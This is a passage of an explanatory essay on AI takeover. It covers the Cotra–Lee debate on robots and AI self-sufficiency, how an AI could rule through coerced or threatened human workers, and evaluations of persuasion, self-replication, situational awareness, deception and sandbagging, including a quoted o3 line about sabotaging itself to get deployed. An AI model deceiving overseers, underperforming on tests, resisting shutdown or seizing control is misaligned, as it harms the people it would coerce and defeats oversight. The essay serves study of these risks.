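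Lee argues mainly from experience. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

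This is good evidence against assuming that a working machine will spread quickly. It is weaker evidence about a world with much better AI, because people designed those robots, wrote their software and ran the companies. Cotra assumes in her forecast that AI will speed up all of that work.

### Robot bodies and hands

Cotra and Lee also disagree about why today's humanoid robots are so limited. Cotra suspects the problem is their software, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

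Lee thinks robot bodies aren't good enough either, and his main example is hands. Walking and dancing are fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors that help with this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so there is little data for training a robot to copy it. Robots might be able to use different senses instead, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for poor cameras.

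Recent reports mostly support Lee about the current state of the technology. Blake (2026) reports in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* that robot hands still regularly fail to adapt to unfamiliar objects and that the robots can't reliably open varied packaging. Tu (2026) reports in *Robotics makers race to commercialize dexterous hands for Physical AI* that companies are investing in the problem. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows; if not, someone still has to invent such a hand.

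Lee concedes that robots' clumsy hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, because people or AIs could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### How many robots, and how long they last

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a very small base. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 robots in the first half of 2026, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought the year's total above 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) estimates third-quarter shipments at 16,500, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier.

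Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. These figures show such a rise, but most of the latest growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, and robots that greet visitors don't bring AI much closer to running a mine.

If the fourth quarter matches the third, manufacturers will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. If that number then doubled every year, total production would reach about 110 million by the end of 2036. Lee thinks replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots, so this pace would roughly fit Cotra's ten years. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports a slower forecast from the market-research firm Berg Insight, implying that production will double about every 19 months. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million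 in about 2041.

The total number of robots ever made overstates how many are working if robots soon break. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If every robot lasted only a week and nobody repaired it, the 55 million made in 2036 would provide about a million working robots at any one time. A human body, by contrast, can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

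AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots will be cheap enough to spread fast anyway. A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of nonstop work. But a robot that broke down permanently after one week would have earned only about $5,000. Blake reports that current humanoid robots run for two to four hours on a charge and that industrial ones cost up to $150,000. A robot at that price would take 5,000 hours to pay for itself, or about 30 weeks of nonstop work.

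Without people, work rather than money would limit the growth of a robot population. The population can grow only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to make another one, including the mining, the power supply and all the parts. Suppose making one takes 2,000 hours of robot work. A robot that lasts a week can work at most 168 hours, so the population would die out. One that lasts a year can work up to 8,760 hours, enough to make four more. Lee's worry about elbows therefore matters even if robots become very cheap.

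*The industrial explosion*, an online essay on how fast robots could multiply, is much more optimistic. It estimates that fully automatic factories could copy themselves about once a year, using current physical technology and with AI doing all the thinking. Lee would presumably object that the hard part is getting to a fully automatic factory. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts or fix what breaks. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to encourage specialised robots for safety reasons. If Lee is right, the market may already be moving that way.

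### What the manuals leave out

The AIs would also need to know how to run everything. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

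Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because chips are in short supply and automating the work would pay well. AIs may also become much better at learning from their mistakes, so they could start a factory using textbooks, do badly at first and improve.

Lee doubts that automation would earn chipmakers so much, since most routine work in their factories is probably automatic already. The remaining work is repairing machines after unusual failures, where unwritten knowledge matters. But he and Cotra agree that anyone who could build more chip factories would make a lot of money. If a shortage of experts prevents this, companies have a strong reason to teach AI what the experts know.

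The incentive is weaker further down the supply chain. A chip factory depends on chemicals, pumps, filters and spare parts from thousands of firms, and few would find it worthwhile to train an AI for one obscure product. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Language models learned programming, essay writing and conversation at about the same time because their training covered so much, and she thinks physical skills will arrive in a similar way.

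While the AIs learned by trial and error, their existing chips would be wearing out. They could switch off most of the chips and keep them as spares, which might give a small population of AIs many years to get one factory working. That would help with Lee's problem of restarting the industry, but an AI that had to run on a fraction of its chips would have little reason to rush to get rid of the people who could do that work.

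### Machines more like living things

Robots and chip factories may not be the only way for an AI to do without people. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny machines that resemble bacteria. These machines might copy themselves within hours from common elements like carbon and oxygen. An AI that ran on them would not need quartz mines or robot arms.

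Lee thinks this might take an entirely new kind of technology and decades of work, though he doesn't call it impossible. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Living bodies may have other abilities, such as healing, that engineers can't copy in steel and plastic.

This is the most demanding kind of team-scale science, and it includes the slow experiments at which AI is still weak. Cotra says it is hard to be confident that the chance is very low, because nobody knows how fast a mind far beyond ours could invent things. She can't forecast self-sufficiency from the number of humanoid robots alone, because an AI might achieve it by the other route.

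### How many people an AI would still need

AI would go through a long period of needing fewer and fewer people before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers now keep the world's AI systems running, and she wants someone to count them properly and track how the number changes.

These workers might not need to be experts. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces who do what an AI tells them. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people were willing to put up with it, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

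Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because the work is so spread out. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that the robots can't. Others have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee guesses that an AI-directed society would need tens of millions of people.

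Even Lee's figure of twenty million workers is only 0.25% of eight billion people. An AI that needed them would have a reason not to cause extinction, but it might have little use for most other people. In practice it would need more than twenty million people, since others would have to feed the workers and raise the next generation, but its need for labour would still protect the species much better than it would protect any particular person.

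Needing fewer people would also make takeover easier for an AI. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could get their help by threatening a few or by recruiting those willing to change sides. Tens of millions of workers would be much harder to win over in secret.

### Why takeover could come first

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people's work too. A dictator can't run the power stations alone, so he uses soldiers, wages and fear to keep the engineers at work. An AI could do something similar long before robots could replace those engineers.

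An AI that wanted to last would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which people work under AI direction, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years, followed by a stage of robot factories. An AI that had taken control could order people to build the robots that would replace them. Before a takeover, it might not need to give any orders, if companies were already automating the same factories for profit.

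An AI that didn't care about surviving long-term could act sooner, because it would only have to meet RAND's requirements, which include working without people for a while but not building new chips. But it would still have to overcome every obstacle that Vermeer's team found. An AI can also achieve most goals more easily if it continues to exist.

Cotra and Lee therefore disagree mostly about when AI could survive our extinction, and much less about when it could take control. If an AI took over in 2030 and Lee's median guess was right, the AI would depend on human workers until the 2070s. It could easily watch those workers through cameras and earpieces, and replace most who refused to obey. It would have more trouble with the few specialists who could repair the chip-making machines, because a strike by them could stop its growth.

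## What tests of current AI systems show

Testers can only work with existing AI models, not the future systems Cotra and Lee were forecasting, and they mostly measure one skill at a time.

### From one question to a list of skills

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misaligned or misused. "Extreme" could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could count as highly dangerous even if it were far from able to take over.

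In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed seven capabilities that could help an AI escape human control. Five roughly match items on the older list.

| Capability | 2023 list | 2026 list | What it could contribute to a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking into computers | yes | no | stolen money, access and control of machines |
| Deception | yes | yes | keeps people from discovering the AI's goals |
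| Persuasion | yes | yes | gets people to do physical work or hand over access |
| Political strategy | yes | no | wins allies and authority |
| Getting or building weapons | yes | no | the means to kill or threaten |
| Long-term planning and independent action | yes | yes | keeps a plan going through setbacks |
| AI research | yes | no | more capable successors |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is in a test) | yes | yes | lets the AI behave well only while people are watching |
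| Self-replication | yes | yes | more copies, and survival after a shutdown |
| Theory of mind (working out what people believe and want) | no | yes | makes lies and persuasion more effective |
| Evading oversight | no | yes | time to prepare |

The 2026 list covers only what an AI would need to escape human control and stay outside it. It leaves out weapons and hacking largely because Bengio and colleagues discuss them in other chapters. Neither list includes physical skills, such as repairing a power station, which an AI would need to outlast humanity.

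Companies soon began testing for these capabilities. Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes trials in which the models tried to persuade or deceive volunteers, and others in which they tried to acquire resources and improve themselves. The models weren't close to succeeding at most of the tasks in the second set of trials. By January 2025 OpenAI had tested its o1 models, or paid others to test them, for every capability on the list in that year's *International AI Safety Report*.

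### The lines that companies draw

AI companies have set thresholds for some of these capabilities, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The companies define these levels by comparing the AI to human work, but the amount of work varies widely between thresholds.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" levels for AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* covers AI research and manipulation.

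| Company | What the AI can do at the threshold | Whose work this resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (CB-1) | meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | an adviser to one person |
| Anthropic (CB-2) | replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | a top specialist |
| Anthropic (AI research) | double the pace of progress in AI | a large part of a company's research staff |
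| OpenAI (High) | help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | one skilled person, copied many times |
| OpenAI (Critical) | automate AI research fully, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | more than a research team |
| Google DeepMind (AI research) | do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | a research team |
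| Google DeepMind (manipulation) | change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe harm | no human comparison |

None of these thresholds marks the point where an AI could take over, and the companies revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons.

Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Mythos 5.2 in November and judged that it had reached neither CB-2 nor the threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon falls short of its thresholds for automating AI research. OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High level for AI research in August 2025, but that judgement is more than a year old, and the company has since announced its "automated research intern".

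*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes some of the evidence behind the decision on CB-2, including a test in which participants had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. One problem involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other involved rare earths. Graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the model apparently made the work about seven times faster. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in time on their own. But the plans probably wouldn't have worked, since no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

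The same model is much better at problems where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, and that it solved two open problems in black hole physics.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never said what result would have changed its mind. He thinks such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes". That seems a little harsh, since Anthropic collects a lot of evidence, but outsiders can't easily check a threshold with no number.

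Mowshowitz and Cotra both reject the decision on AI research, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These views are compatible because Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of the whole company's research. A company can cross it with a model that couldn't replace a research team, even though the threshold sounds much harder to meet than replacing one.

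### Persuasion

Companies disagree about whether to track persuasion as a danger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own five months later.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents, both human and AI, received personal details about the participant, such as age and political party. Without these details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people. With them, it was more persuasive about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

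In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and telling it to use a particular strategy did so by up to 27%. Personalizing the arguments or using a larger model mattered less. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. So a company could make a model considerably more persuasive without making it more intelligent, and a test of the ordinary version wouldn't show how persuasive it could become.

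Both studies measured only opinions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) came closer to measuring a real decision. About 2,300 Americans talked with an AI that supported one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

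These results partly support Karnofsky's claim that persuasion has little effect on how people vote. A four-point shift could decide a close election, but it is a much smaller effect than getting an official to betray their employer. The averages also don't show how the most easily influenced people responded, and an AI might need to persuade only a few of them.

A misaligned AI would also have to avoid suspicion. In a 2024 study at Anthropic, Benton and colleagues had people make business decisions under time pressure, with help from an AI that was secretly trying to steer them to the wrong choice. The more aggressively the AI did this, the more often people chose wrongly, but the more suspicious they became. An AI with a secret plan may not get another chance to influence people once they suspect it.

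### Self-replication

To copy itself to other computers without help, an AI would have to obtain its own files, find machines to run on, start the copy and keep it running.

*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 groups, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models were good at renting cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving rapidly.

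"Did well" is a low bar here. It means that the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would pass:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an AI that can try again in private, but it would be close to useless if every failure set off an alarm.

Pan and colleagues (2025) reported a more alarming result in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. But these systems had access to their own files, and nobody was defending the machines. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could escape from a company that guards its files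 closely.

The two studies are largely consistent. Copying a program is easy once an AI has the files and a machine to put them on, but getting both in secret was still too hard for the models of early 2025. An AI might avoid some of the hardest steps with human help, such as having a person pass an identity check on its behalf. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that an AI could pay people to supply skills it lacks.

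Researchers have since published more studies of self-replication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites several of them but still describes such work as evidence about "specific component capabilities". It also repeats the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that current AI systems' abilities are too weak to cause a loss of control.

### Nineteen studies, graded

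In October 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and five co-authors published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which examines how good this kind of evidence is. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that writers on AI risk consider important for loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

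Three of the authors independently graded each assessment on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote:

- *Construct validity* is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model might recognise a published test from its training data, for example, and seem to know more about itself than it does.
- *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property or only a small part of it.
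- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence *speculative*. If most grades were "proceed with caution", Uuk and colleagues called the property *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*, depending on which way the evidence pointed. If most were "reasonable", they called it *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely".

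| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency (acting independently towards goals) | 3 | weakly plausible |
| Self-replication | 2 | speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score it) | 2 | weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | weakly plausible |
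| Situational awareness | 6 | weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as "weakly plausible". This summarises the eight verdicts without using a formula, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI. That could happen with an AI that had almost no power, so the verdict is even weaker support for the possibility of a takeover. They leave out cases where people gradually hand decisions over to AI.

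The table also mixes skills with tendencies. Reward hacking, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation are mostly tendencies, so they matter less if we assume that an AI is misaligned. The most relevant evidence is then about agency, self-replication, persuasion, situational awareness and deception.

The studies did worst on external validity, where none received the top grade. One study tested how 16 models reacted to the threat of being shut down, but its scenarios made a harmful act the only way to protect the model's goal. A model that chose that act might be trying to survive, or just solving the problem it was given. Uuk and colleagues mention a comparison with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find human-like abilities in animals were too quick to see them.

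Self-replication got the lowest label because the graders gave Pan's study and *RepliBench* equal weight, and their results conflict. But both found that models could do parts of what self-replication requires.

The verdict on situational awareness looks the most out of date. It depends heavily on one well-designed study in which models failed. It is also the least stable verdict, since Uuk and colleagues found that it would change to "weakly plausible" if graders had scored the studies more leniently and to "highly implausible" if they had been stricter. Bengio and colleagues wrote months earlier but covered some newer models, and they reported that leading models regularly identify test questions as tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 focused largely on how their test was scored.

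Strategic deception was the most stable positive finding. It was at least weakly plausible under strict grading and highly plausible under lenient grading. Most of the other positive findings dropped to "speculative" under strict grading.

All 19 studies covered models available up to mid-2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, agents could handle tasks more than four times as long by the time the review appeared. However, the selection of studies probably makes the models look somewhat more dangerous than a complete survey would, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and striking results attract more attention than failures do.

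### Why the scores don't add up

To take over, an AI would have to combine many skills in the right order over a long time, so tests of one skill at a time provide little evidence about whether it could succeed.

As Barak and Edelman pointed out, the risks mount up over a long plan. If a plan has ten steps, an AI has a 90% chance of completing each one, and any failure ends the plan, it will succeed only about 35% of the time. If the AI can instead try each step up to three times, its chance at each step rises to 99.9%, and the chance for the whole plan is:

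0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

The AI is equally skilled in both cases. The difference is whether people notice its failures and respond, which depends on the people at least as much as on the AI.

One skill can also strengthen or replace another. A model that can detect when it is being tested can hide its other abilities, and one that is good at persuasion may not need to be good at hacking, because somebody might give it the password. In other cases, one missing skill could make the whole attempt fail. A model that is excellent at hacking but can't keep a copy of itself running might lose whatever it gains when its developer shuts it down.

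TakeOverBench, a website from the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI, attempts to combine the scores anyway. It tracks the nine capabilities from 2023, using public test results where suitable ones exist, and links them to four takeover scenarios. A scenario looks closer as models improve at the skills it requires.

This assumes that the public tests are good proxies for the dangerous skills, which may not be true for political strategy. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a model with this skill might score highly in forecasting competitions, and AI systems have since taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup. But an AI could be good at predicting elections without knowing how to win them.

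TakeOverBench also relies on the assumptions that its scenarios include every skill an AI would need and that progress in skill means progress towards takeover. Sceptics like Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second assumption, because a change in AI's access could make a takeover easier or harder without changing the scores. The site can therefore show which skills are improving, but it can't measure how far away a takeover is.

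### When the model is too good for the test

Some tests have become too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research.

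METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Four months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The two statements use different standards of reliability, so AI systems improved less over those months than the comparison suggests. The improvement still helps explain why Kinniment and colleagues say such abilities are getting harder to measure. Testers have to design a task that takes weeks, find people who can do it for comparison, and grade the results before the next model comes out.

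A low score is also hard to interpret if the model might be deliberately underperforming. Bengio and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3, which wrote in its reasoning during one test, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. An AI that did this consistently would appear safe even after its abilities had become dangerous.

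Companies therefore don't rely on ability tests alone. Anthropic's August risk report makes eight main claims in its case that the danger from misaligned models is low. Only the first, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is mainly about ability. Most of the others are about whether the models are misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. The report also lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

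More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. Researchers would have to let an AI try to corrupt a real general to find out whether it could, and release it to find out whether it could survive a worldwide effort to delete it. Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be impossible for the most dangerous properties under responsible research practices. A careful experiment uses a simulated general and a closed network, where the AI might succeed but still fail against real opponents, or might fail because it recognised the simulation.

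Accidents can supply some of the missing evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faced a real company's defences, and no responsible researcher would have set up that experiment on purpose. But Uuk and colleagues warn that people might not detect the most serious incidents, or might not be able to recover from them.
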